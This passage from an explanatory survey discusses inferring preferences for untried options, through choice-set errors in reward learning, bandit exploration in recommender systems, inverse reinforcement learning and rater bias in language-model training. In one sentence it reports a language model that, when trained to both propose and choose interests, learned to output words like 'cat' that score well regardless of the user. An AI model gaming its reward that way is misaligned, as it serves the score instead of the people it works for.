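| A3 | Yes | Some options missing, some wrongly included | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too long | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Some options missing, some wrongly included | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so most of these mistakes did no harm. Average regret was also close to 0 when the person could choose the best option. Swapping the robot's list with the person's turns A1 into A2 and reverses the sign of the regret. A list that was too short tended to make the robot overconfident, and one that was too long made it underconfident.

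Unprecedented options that people would have liked best belong in the B classes, where average regret was higher and reached 24.7 in one B3 case. The robot does worst when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, the person had only two routes, both poor, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the other, even worse route and included several shorter ones with less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted a long route with plenty of lava, when the person wanted the opposite.

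A planner could make the same mistake in the Mukungwa valley before the bridge was built. Villagers walked three hours to a narrower crossing because swimming across might have killed them. If the planner didn't think of swimming and assumed that a safe boat was always available at a low fare, the walk would be the worst option the planner considered. The planner would then infer that the villagers enjoy long walks and expect them to have little use for a bridge.

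The mistake is hard to detect. The robot can tell that its list of options is wrong if a person does something that isn't on it, but it gets no such warning when the list includes an option the person never had. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also listed one that ended elsewhere and avoided the lava. This extra route made the robot's estimate of what the person wanted very inaccurate, with a regret of 0.67.

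Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a longer list, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This is a sensible way to guard against the worst mistakes, at least if real choices resemble these small simulations. But if the best option was never available, adding it to the list puts the robot in B2, where it still counts that option as refused. For an option never offered before, the analyst needs a record of what was actually on offer.

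### Options whose merits are hard to see

Shoppers may also notice an option without noticing what is good about it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this for people who compare two answers from an AI system. In the usual logit model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over the other (the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities of being chosen) equal the difference in their values, Δ. In Xing's model they equal η + βΔ, where β measures how much of the difference people take in and η is a bias towards one answer unrelated to its value, such as a habit of choosing the first one shown.

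If people choose each answer half the time, the usual model gives the two equal estimates. But in Xing's terms, the comparison may be hard because the difference is hidden. When β is 0 and people have no lean towards either answer, they choose at random even if one is far better. Weak attention alone pulls estimates towards a tie, so a new option looks worse than it is if its merits are hidden, and better if its faults are.

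A lean towards the familiar pushes estimates for new options down. Suppose a new kind of answer is better than the usual kind by 2 units, so that fully attentive people with no lean would choose it 88% of the time. If people take in only a quarter of the difference and lean towards the familiar by 1 unit, the log-odds are 0.25 × 2 − 1, or −0.5, and they choose the new answer only 38% of the time. If attention is equal across all comparisons and the lean works like a fixed bonus for each familiar answer, a single set of scores will fit the choices perfectly, so no test of consistency could expose the mistake. Xing proves more generally that it is impossible to separate value from attention and lean using choices alone.

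When attention varies between comparisons, the ranking can be wrong even if most people choose the better answer in every comparison. Suppose three answers are worth 2, 1 and 0. People choose the best over the middle one 60% of the time, the best over the worst 60% of the time, and the middle over the worst 88% of the time, because the worst answer's faults happen to be obvious next to the middle one. If each pair comes up equally often, the usual model ranks the middle answer first, because its large win over the worst answer outweighs the best answer's two narrow wins.

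There is some indirect evidence of this in real votes. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. No single set of scores could fully explain the results, and chance alone would produce a discrepancy of that size less than 1% of the time. But the discrepancy was small, and it could also have come from combining votes by different people on different questions.

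Collecting more votes can help, but halving β roughly quadruples the number needed to tell which of two similar answers is better. Timing people's decisions may help more. Xing used data from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference between the bars, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. It is uncertain how well this would work for preferences, because the bar task had correct answers and known differences.

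## What recommender systems learn by showing unfamiliar items

A recommender system can show an unfamiliar item to a few people and record how they respond, instead of relying on a default value for it. Engineers call this exploration. Platforms with billions of users have run experiments on it, and these provide some of the best evidence on how people react to things they couldn't choose before.

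### The feedback loop

A recommender system learns from people's responses to the items it shows and uses them to choose what to show next. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Facebook user who would like basketball videos but has never come across one there. The system has no data on this interest, so it keeps recommending other things.

Because of this loop, even a brief change in what people see can have lasting effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised field experiment with a temporary content moderation campaign meant to promote social good. Users responded, the recommender system learned from their responses, and the mix of categories in their feeds shifted. The platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended, which nobody had intended. The researchers suggest that platforms could use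 carefully designed campaigns to find latent preferences.

In the simplest version of the loop, a site shows each visitor one of two videos. Visitors watch video A 40% of the time when it is shown to them, and video B 60% of the time. The site shows each video once, then always shows the one with the higher watch rate so far. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that A's first visitor watches it and B's first visitor does not, which puts A's rate at 100% and B's at 0%. A's rate will then fall towards 40%, but it can never reach 0%, because one person has already watched A. The site therefore never shows B again, and loses an average of one watch in every five visits.

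Researchers call this rule greedy and the problem a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A longer trial at the start makes the mistake rarer but does not prevent it. If the site shows each video ten times, there is still a 5% chance that three or fewer visitors watch B, and A's rate will then probably stay above B's. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that for any trial length fixed in advance, there is some set of options for which the greedy learner's expected losses keep growing in proportion to time.

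Greedy learning can work if the site has enough information about how the options are related. Suppose its operators know that one of two videos, A and B, has a watch rate of 60% and the other 40%, but not which is which. Once A's observed rate settles near 40%, B must be the better video, even though the site has hardly shown it. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that greedy learning succeeds in the long run only when a poor option's own results reveal, in this way, that another option is better.

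People can also fail to discover better options when no recommender system is involved. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) considers people who arrive one after another, choose between two options of unknown value and tell everyone who comes later the result. Suppose people expect the first option to be worth 6 and the second 5. The first person tries the first option and finds that it is worth 5.5. That is still more than 5, so everyone afterwards chooses it too, and nobody finds out that the second option is worth 9.

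A learner that returns to disappointing options, but less often, will also tend to underestimate them. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which an option's results vary around a true average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, and otherwise only once more. If the first two results average +1, the ten further results bring the expected average down to 0.17, but if they average −1, the single further result raises it only to −0.67. The final estimate is 0.14 too low on average, and 59% of learners underestimate the option.

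Bayesian learners, who take the size of the sample into account, avoid the error on average. But Denrell shows that most of them still end up with an estimate below the average value of such options, while a minority end up with higher estimates that balance out the low ones. The effect reverses if a learner collects more data after a bad start than after a good one. Since most learners do the opposite, Denrell's result is a sound reason to expect low estimates, and it doesn't depend on any default value. However, it applies to options that somebody has tried a few times, so it doesn't cover options that have never been offered before.

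### Why even an ideal learner may give up

The greedy site gives up on video B too easily, but even a site that plans ahead may never find the better video. Rothschild (1974) showed this in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* by considering a seller who chooses from a limited set of prices, does not know how many people will buy at each, and values future profit somewhat less than present profit. Even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn what demand is, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) explain in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*.

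A video site can permanently drop a video that is better than its usual one, even when it follows the best policy. Suppose half of all visitors watch the usual video, and the site adds a new one that either 80% or 20% would watch, with equal probability. The site values a watch on each visit at 90% of a watch on the previous visit. Its best policy is to show the new video until the visitors who ignored it outnumber those who watched it by two, and then return to the usual video permanently. At that point, the chance that the new video is the more popular one has fallen to 1 in 17, and showing it further would, on average, lose more than it gained. But if 80% of visitors would watch the new video, there is still a 1 in 16 chance that the site will drop it.

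A more patient site makes this mistake less often. If it values each visit at 99% of the one before, it waits until the gap is three before dropping a video, and the chance of dropping a good one falls to 1 in 64. But even an optimal learner always has some chance of settling on an inferior option when the options are independent and the future counts for less than the present (Francetich and Kreps 2023, *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*).

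A seller who looks only one sale ahead can keep charging the wrong price indefinitely, even without bad luck. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, with prices converted to euros, the share of customers who buy at price p is either 1.4 − 0.09p or 0.8 − 0.03p. The best price is about €7.80 in the first case and €13.30 in the second. A seller who thinks the second case is twice as likely as the first will charge exactly €10. Half of the customers buy at that price in either case, so the seller never learns which case is true and never changes the price. This loses 6–8% of the possible revenue, and if the first case is true, the extra customers who would have bought at €7.80 remain latent demand. Harrison and colleagues show that modest changes to the policy, which keep the seller away from such uninformative prices, put a limit on the total loss.

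### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

Engineers usually avoid permanent mistakes by giving uncertain items extra chances. One method scores each item by an upper confidence bound, which is the top of the plausible range for its value. In a common version, the score is

m + √(2 ln t / n)

where m is the share of visitors who watched the item when the site showed it, n is the number of times the site has shown it, and t is the total number of visits so far. Suppose 400 of 1,000 visitors have watched A, while B's only visitor ignored it. A scores 0.52 and B scores 3.72, so the site shows B. If 60% of visitors then watch B, it will soon have the better record and keep its place. If only 10% do, its score will fall below A's after about 80 showings. Since ln t keeps growing, the site eventually gives every item another chance, though the gaps between chances get longer.

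William Thompson proposed another method in 1933, now called Thompson sampling. The site keeps a probability distribution for each item's watch rate, draws one number at random from each, and shows the item with the highest draw. Suppose the site began by treating every possible rate as equally likely. A's draws will nearly all be close to 40%. B has had one visitor, who ignored it, so its draws will exceed 40% about 36% of the time, and the site will show it on roughly that share of visits. If the next nine visitors shown B also ignore it, its share falls to about one visit in 280. If six of its first ten visitors watch it, its share rises to about 90%.

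Both methods keep testing items that Rothschild's seller would have dropped permanently. This testing reduces immediate reward somewhat, so a company will want to know whether what it learns is worth the loss.

### Measuring the value of exploration

Exploration makes recommendations worse at first, because unfamiliar items are usually less appealing than the items they replace. Its benefits come later and reach other people, so they tend to be missed in an ordinary A/B test, which compares a random group of users who get a change with the rest. Suppose half of the users see some exploratory videos, and a few of these turn out to be hits, which the system then recommends to everybody. Both halves enjoy the hits, but only the exploring half saw the less appealing videos, so exploration looks purely harmful in the test.

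In 2023 a team at Google avoided this problem on a short-video platform by dividing the videos as well as the users. Each group of users had its own part of the catalogue, so a hit from one group could not spread to the other. The system explored more in one part than in the other, and with more exploration about 50% more items reached a high level of engagement. To test whether users gain from having more good items available, the team then removed part of the catalogue for some users, who became less satisfied. Together the results suggest that exploration benefits users in the long run, but the link between them is indirect, because the second test measured the loss from removing existing videos, and the videos that exploration adds could matter more or less than those.

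Mahajan and colleagues measured the drawbacks of showing unfamiliar videos separately from the benefits on Facebook Watch, a video service with more than a billion monthly viewers. To find unfamiliar creators for a user, their system followed chains of shared viewers from the creators the user already watched. Thompson sampling chose among these creators, whose videos made up about 6% of what users saw in the groups that received them. The researchers trained two versions of the recommendation model on equal amounts of data, one with the responses to exploratory videos and one without. Over four weeks, they compared three groups of users with a group that had neither the exploratory videos nor the model trained on responses to them.

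| Group | Engagement | Strong connections to creators |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos, model trained without the responses | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| No exploratory videos, model trained with the responses | +0.28% | No clear change |
| Exploratory videos, model trained with the responses | No clear change | +3.50% |

The first row shows the downside of exploration, and the second shows the benefit of the data it produces. Users in the second row got a better model because other people had watched the unfamiliar videos. A user who cared only about their own feed would therefore want everyone else to do the exploring.

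A user had a strong connection to a creator after engaging with that creator's videos a certain number of times within a set period. Users can't form a connection with a creator they never see, so showing them more new creators should increase connections almost automatically. The 3.50% rise in connections is therefore less informative than the smaller 0.28% gain in engagement. Both models had the same amount of training data, so the engagement gain shows that the model learned more from responses to unfamiliar videos than from the ordinary responses they replaced.

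### Two findings from 2026

Older exploration systems, including the one at Meta, drew on patterns in what users had already watched. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, argue that such systems remain inside the feedback loop. A language model has also learned from text outside the platform, so it may be able to suggest interests that a system trained only on the platform's data would not. Their system at Google used one language model to propose new interests and a second, trained on users' responses, to choose among them. When they tried to train a single model to do both, the model proposed words that tended to score well, such as "cat" and "toys", regardless of the user.

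Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, tested a related system on a Google video platform with billions of users. A small language model read the titles of videos a person had watched, summarised the person's existing interests, and proposed new ones related to them. For each request, the system picked one existing and one proposed interest at random and looked for videos that matched them. The platform's ranker then scored both kinds of video as it would any others and decided which ones to show.

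Videos from the proposed interests got 40.91% fewer impressions than videos from the existing ones, but when they appeared, people were 13.6% more likely to watch them. Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that the ranker is poor at surfacing novel content and that the language model found interests that a traditional system misses. Across the platform, the whole system raised both watch time and the number of topics people engaged with by 0.04%.

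In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite problem at Taobao. The ranker predicted about 4% more clicks than items in familiar categories received (a predicted-to-actual ratio of 1.042), and about 15% more for categories the user had not seen recently (1.147). Fan and colleagues think that when the ranker has no history for a person in a category, it relies on how the category's typical audience behaves, which is too optimistic for someone who has never chosen the category.

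They then added extra items from unfamiliar categories to the pool of candidates, choosing them in three ways.

| How they chose the extra items | Newly encountered categories | Total video views |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.12% | −0.17% |
| High scores in the past day, but never shown | +0.55% | +0.02% |
| High scores in the past 30 days, but never shown | +3.47% | +0.36% |

Rankers score hundreds of candidates for each request and show only a few, so over a month each active user builds up a long list of items that scored well but ranked below the ones shown. When Taobao later offered these items, the number of videos that people watched to the end also rose, by 2.62%, but only the 3.47% rise was statistically significant. These items did about as well as the average item on the platform, although 86% of them came from categories the user had not seen recently.

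### Could selection explain the difference?

Google's ranker seems to have scored unfamiliar items too low and Taobao's too high. But people can respond only to items that a ranker has selected to show them, and this selection could produce either result.

Suppose a ranker makes no mistakes and shows every video that a person has at least a 10% chance of watching. It receives 1,000 candidates from the person's existing interests, each with an 11% chance, and 1,000 from proposed interests, of which 591 have a 12.5% chance and 409 have a 2% chance. It shows all the candidates from existing interests and 591 from proposed interests, which is 41% fewer. The person is 13.6% more likely to watch a shown video if it came from the proposed interests. Both percentages match Google's results, even though this ranker has not underrated anything and the average candidate from the proposed interests was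 worse than the average candidate from the existing ones.

Now suppose a different ranker is correct on average but imprecise, and every item has a 10% chance of a click. The ranker has plenty of data on familiar categories, so it scores half of those items at 10.4% and half at 9.6%. It has less data on unfamiliar categories, so it scores half of those items at 11.5% and half at 8.5%. If it shows only items that score above 10%, predicted clicks will exceed actual clicks by 4% for familiar items and by 15% for unfamiliar ones, almost exactly as at Taobao. Yet this ranker does not overrate unfamiliar items on average, because it underrates half of them by the same amount. Those items are never shown, so the click log contains no evidence of the underestimates.

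Both findings could be true of the same ranker, because they measure different things. A ranker might predict a watch rate of 14.3% for unfamiliar items and 11.5% for familiar ones, when the actual rates were 12.5% and 11%. It would overrate the unfamiliar items by more, but they would still be the better choice.

Selection may be only part of the explanation, because Google's candidates may have been better than Taobao's before either ranker scored them. The language model at Google proposed topics related to what a person already watched, such as wildlife documentaries for someone who likes photography and dogs. Taobao's unsuccessful test picked items at random, including new ones with no record, and most random suggestions are presumably poor.

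The random test at Taobao is also hard to interpret, because the extra items only joined the pool of candidates and still had to get past the ranker. If many had reached users, the number of newly encountered categories should have risen by more than 0.12%, whether or not people liked what they saw. The ranker may therefore have rejected most of them, in which case the test is weak evidence of how users would have responded. To measure that response, a platform would have to show users a random sample of the candidates its ranker rejects.

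Taobao's successful method cannot help answer this question either, because it reuses items the ranker had already scored highly. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the ranker scores unseen items. An item that the ranker wrongly scores low never joins the list, however much the person would have liked it. The 3.47% rise shows that people had unmet interests the system could already predict, but nobody knows how many it could not predict.

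### How much novelty users accept

Exploration also depends on users' patience, since people who leave the site provide no more data. In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) asked more than 600 people to find a film they would like to watch on an invented streaming service. A panel beside the catalogue recommended five films, and the researchers varied how many of them they picked at random. According to Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, one or two random films made no significant difference to how relevant or helpful people found the recommendations. With three or more, ratings fell and people interacted with the panel much less, so too much exploration also reduces how much the system can learn.

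Random films are close to a worst case, so people might accept a larger number of well-chosen ones. But each person in the experiment chose only one film, on a service they would never use again. Someone who gets two irrelevant suggestions out of five every evening for a year might well be less tolerant.

People also differ in how much novelty they want. In *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) interviewed and surveyed users of a film recommendation site. Many found narrow recommendations useful, and a smaller number explicitly wanted more breadth. This suggests that many users would regard exploration as a nuisance. It doesn't show that most users have no latent interests, because people may not miss a kind of film they have never seen.

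Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, used old records of film ratings and music listening to look for the point at which more variety stops helping. The benefits often levelled off or became erratic as variety increased, and this happened sooner for users with short histories. That would be a problem for recommender systems, which have the least data on those users. But one of the study's main measures was whether a list of recommendations contained the item the person later chose in the old data, and the person made that choice without seeing the list. A list of unfamiliar items will nearly always score badly on this measure, even if the person would have loved them, so the study is weak evidence about how much unfamiliarity people will tolerate.

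A platform may make unfamiliar items more acceptable by explaining why it suggests them. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a five-week test on a streaming service with tens of millions of members. Members who saw explanations written by a language model watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them than members who saw none. The effect was tiny, but it fits the idea that people sometimes pass over a new option because its merits are hard to see.

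### New to a user or new to the world

Nearly all the items in these experiments were new to a particular user but had already been seen by other people. At Taobao, a category counted as a discovery if the user had not seen it for 15 days, even if they had seen it before then. At Meta, the system found new creators through viewers they shared with familiar ones, which would not work for a creator nobody had watched. When a ranker gives a high score to a video that one person has never seen, it is usually relying on the responses of thousands of people who have.

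The experiments still show that people will watch things they could not choose before, and that records of past viewing leave out some of what they like. Some of that liking may develop only once they start watching. The experiments do not show that learners generally undervalue unfamiliar items. The Taobao ranker's predictions were too high for the unfamiliar items that people saw, and nobody measured its errors on the ones they did not see.

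A newly uploaded video that nobody has watched comes closest to an unprecedented option. A system that uses upper confidence bounds will try it at once, because an option that has never been tried has an infinite score. But no exploration method can try a video until somebody has made and uploaded it, and trying new videos this way is practical only because a failed trial wastes just a few seconds of a few people's time. A town without a boat to the island would have to hire one before it could explore in the same way.

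## Inferring human values from behaviour in AI systems

A video site can test whether people like a new video by showing it to a few of them. An AI system that plans someone's journeys or advises a council often can't run such a test before it has to act. Many researchers hope these systems could instead learn people's goals by watching what they do, and use those goals to judge options that nobody has been offered before.

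The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning. It searches for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores highly on it. As Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this resembles revealed preference in economics. The main difference is that inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences of actions, where each action affects which options the person has next.

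In this field, an environment consists of the states a person can be in, the actions they can take, and the dynamics, which are the rules for where each action leads. A system that only has to copy someone in a familiar environment doesn't need to know their reward function. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that predicting what people will do in a changed environment may require knowing the rewards they actually face. They compare this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that people's decision rules change when policy does.

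### A ferry that never runs

Nadia takes the bus to work on most days and the train on the others. The transport map also shows a ferry, but it has never run. A reward function that gives 3 to the bus, 2 to the train and 0 to the ferry could explain her journeys. So could one that gives the ferry 100 or −100, because she can't take the ferry and its reward never affects her choices. Cao and colleagues note in one of their proofs that nobody can identify the reward for a state that a person can't reach, since nobody sees how the person acts there.

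Nadia's behaviour can leave her preferences unclear even for places she does reach. On Saturdays she takes the coastal bus to the market. She may love the market or the ride along the sea. As long as the bus ends at the market, both explanations predict the same trips.

Cao and colleagues worked out how much freedom this leaves. They assume that people choose better actions more often but not always, as in a logit model, and that the observer knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state. Pick any number v(s) for each state. The reward function

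f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

then explains the behaviour perfectly. Here π(a|s) is how often the person takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this leads to state s′. The number γ is how much the person values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now, and λ is how random their choices are. Under this reward function, v(s) is the value of being in state s, counting everything that may follow, and the observer can set it freely. With ten states and three actions, the reward function has 30 numbers. The behaviour fixes only 20 of them, because the three shares in each state must add up to 1, so ten remain free.

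### Watching people in more than one environment

If the bus company moves the end of the coastal route to the stadium and Nadia still takes the bus, she probably likes the ride. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies a learner that can make changes like this and watch what the person does.

They first set aside some harmless ambiguity. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to all of them, changes no decision, just as counting in dollars or cents doesn't change what a shopper buys. The ambiguity about the market and the ride does matter once the route changes, but the right experiment can remove it.

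Amin and Singh imagined an experimenter who can connect any state to any other. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the person stay or switch, which halves the candidates each time until only the best state is left. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. A single environment can contain these choices for all the states. With 64 states, the experimenter would need about 19 environments: six to find the best state, six to find the worst, and seven to place all the others to within 1% of the distance between the best and worst.

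This procedure would reveal what the ferry is worth to Nadia, but only because the experimenter would be offering her a ferry. Amin and Singh accept that this much control is unrealistic, so they also considered a learner that must choose from a fixed list of environments. If it always picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, it does nearly as well as the best possible plan, provided it can observe somewhat more environments. They tested this in mazes of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. When the learner saw only one maze, even the best method they tried misjudged some square by more than 5.

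Cao and colleagues proved that a person's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines their reward function, apart from an added constant. "Sufficiently different" means roughly that no shift of reward between now and later leaves the behaviour unchanged in both. But the proof assumes that the observer knows how the person acts in every state, so observing Nadia in a second town without a ferry would not help to infer how much she values the ferry.

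It also assumes perfect knowledge, which no finite record provides. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of towns that each have one good place and one bad place. In the first town, people land in the bad place 75% of the time whatever they do. In the second, their actions change the odds only slightly. The towns differ enough to satisfy the mathematical condition for two environments, yet a reward function that swaps good and bad fits the behaviour perfectly in the first town and almost perfectly in the second. In a third town, where people can choose to stay in the good place, a system with the swapped reward function would usually leave it.

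### Rewards that fail to transfer

Skalse and Abate proved that, in general, there is no guarantee that a reward function learned in one environment can be trusted in another. In their example, a person moves around a slippery grid. A person who tries to go right lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. The following two reward functions have the properties Skalse and Abate describe.

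| Where the person lands | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|
| Directly right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Directly up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Directly left | −1 | 1 |

Under both reward functions, A and B, trying to go right earns 1 on average, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. A person with either function would behave the same on the slippery grid. If the grid dries out, so that people land exactly where they aim, A rewards going right and B rewards going left. The problem is the same as with the fast, quiet buses. Direct and diagonal landings always came in the same mixture, so only the value of the mixture could be inferred from behaviour.

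A change in patience can do similar damage. Suppose Nadia values a reward one step later at 90% of the same reward now. Adding 9 to the reward for entering a café and subtracting 10 from the reward for leaving it on the next step doesn't change the café's appeal to her, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. For someone who values the later reward at only 80%, the same change makes the café more attractive by 1, since 9 − 0.8 × 10 = 1. If both adjustments are a thousand times larger, the café outweighs everything else for that person.

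Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard models of behaviour, after even a tiny change in the dynamics, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour disagree as much as possible about the new environment. This is consistent with the result of Cao and colleagues, who use two environments and assume that a reward depends on the action and not on where it leads. Skalse and Abate's result also concerns the worst case. Few people would love diagonal landings and hate direct ones, and a learner that prefers simple reward functions would choose A. But that preference is an assumption about people that the behaviour on the slippery grid can't confirm.

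The learner also needs a correct account of how people act on what they want. Skalse and Abate prove that a method which assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption, and people are often impatient or mistaken. (A wrong list of the person's options is another error of this kind.)

### Choosing the most informative demonstrations

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) works out how much a learner gains by choosing its environments carefully. In each round, the learner picks an environment from a fixed list, watches an expert perform the task there, and updates its estimate of the expert's reward function, which is a weighted sum of known features. This suits a robotics laboratory, where moving objects is easy but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. The aim is a reward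 function that leads to good behaviour in every environment on the list, including the one where it does worst.

One way to measure what an environment can teach is to ask how much the expert's behaviour there would change if the reward weights changed slightly. This depends on the direction of the change, such as more weight on speed and less on comfort. If a change in some direction would not affect the behaviour, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal anything about the weights in that direction. This happens with rewards in states that nobody can reach, and with shifts between earlier and later rewards that cancel out. It also happens with the reward weight for the ferry in any environment without one.

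The learner first cycles through the whole list of environments, because it does not yet know enough to choose well. After that, it picks the environment that should reveal most about the directions in which its estimate is still uncertain. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the largest loss on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many separate directions the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments, although a longer list lengthens the first phase.

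For an environment outside the list, the limit on the loss has two parts. In simplified form it is

A/N + C·g·B²

where N is the number of demonstrations and A and C are constants. The term g measures how much good behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that nothing on the list reveals, and B is the largest overall size of the weights that the analyst considers possible. If A is 100 and the second part is 5, the limit is 15 after ten demonstrations, 6 after a hundred and still 5 after a million. Only a different list of environments can reduce the second part. The true loss may be smaller, for instance if Nadia turns out not to care about ferries. But the guarantee depends on B, which the analyst has to assume, and doubling B makes the second part four times as large.

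Villin and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated mazes with the same three goals and different walls. A version that chose mazes actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. Their claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this version, which the guarantees don't cover. The guarantees apply to a version that began by cycling, and it took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the one that chose actively from the start.

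The learner often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. The expert then wandered evenly among the squares it could reach, which showed that they were all worth the same. Watching people who can't get what they want can therefore be informative, though here it revealed nothing about the goals behind the walls.

In another test, the learner saw 100 demonstrations from ten environments, and the researchers then tried its reward function in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100.

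| How the learner chose | Training environments all about equally different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| Actively from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling first, then actively | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling only | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Actively choosing environments made little difference when all were about equally informative. It helped more when some were nearly redundant, but it did not bring the loss close to zero. The conditions were also favourable, since the simulated experts behaved exactly as the method assumes and the researchers had listed every feature in advance. If a new option has an unlisted feature, the formula does not include that feature as a source of error.

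### Rewards that designers write down

Sometimes a designer writes a reward function for a system instead of letting it learn from behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that the system should treat this function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a complete definition of it.

In one example, a designer writes a robot's reward function with grass and dirt paths in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered. If the robot takes the reward function literally, it may treat lava as harmless and drive across it.

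The alternative is to ask which true goals would have led the designer to write this function. The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a function if it produces good behaviour, by their own standards, in the environment they have in mind. No route in that environment crosses lava, so the true weight on lava is multiplied by zero for every function the designer could have written. The written function therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. The robot plans for the least favourable of the goals it still considers plausible, so it goes round the lava.

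Whether this caution is wise depends on what the robot might gain or lose. Suppose a robot gains 4 points by taking a shortcut over unfamiliar ground if the ground is safe, and loses 100 if it is not. Crossing is worthwhile on average only if the chance of danger is below 4%, so a robot that knows nothing about the ground should probably stay off it. Now suppose the robot gains 40 points by trying an unfamiliar footbridge if it is sound, and loses 20 in wasted time if it is closed. Trying the footbridge is worthwhile on average unless the chance of a closure is above two thirds, but a robot that plans for the worst would refuse it as well as the shortcut.

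The robot can't use the written reward function to tell lava from a footbridge, since the designer had neither in mind. It needs other knowledge, such as what usually happens to machines on very hot ground. It could also ask the designer, in which case caution has much less of a downside. If it neither asks nor tries the unfamiliar option, it never gets the evidence that would correct it, which is the same problem the pessimistic learners have.

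### Language models and familiar answers

Developers train language models partly on people's comparisons of answers. Raters see only answers that a model or person has already produced, so an idea that nobody wrote down gets no rating. An unusual idea that does get rated may face a further disadvantage.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters favour familiar text even when it is no better. From an existing collection of rated answers, they compared answers to the same question that had equal scores for correctness. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model, which has learned only to predict text, gave it a higher probability. Typical answers may also be clearer or easier to use, so some of this preference could reflect a real difference in quality.

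If it is a bias, training amplifies it. Suppose raters score an answer y by its true merit plus α log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the base model gives it. The usual training method looks for answers with high scores but applies a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

π(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true merit/β)

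With no bias, α is 0, and two equally good answers keep the relative frequency they had in the base model. If they started at 80% and 20% and α is twice β, the exponent is 3. The odds then rise from 4:1 to 64:1, and the less familiar answer appears only 1.5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues found that they could still recover the unusual answers by asking models for several answers with a probability for each. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as an ordinary request did. The finding matters for new goods and policies to the extent that unfamiliar ideas also read as unfamiliar text, which seems likely, though the study did not measure it.

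### Values or surface features

A language model may also infer the wrong preference from past choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment, even if this means a longer wait. All of these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant could infer that the patient values explanations or that the patient likes family doctors, and the difference matters when the patient needs a specialist.

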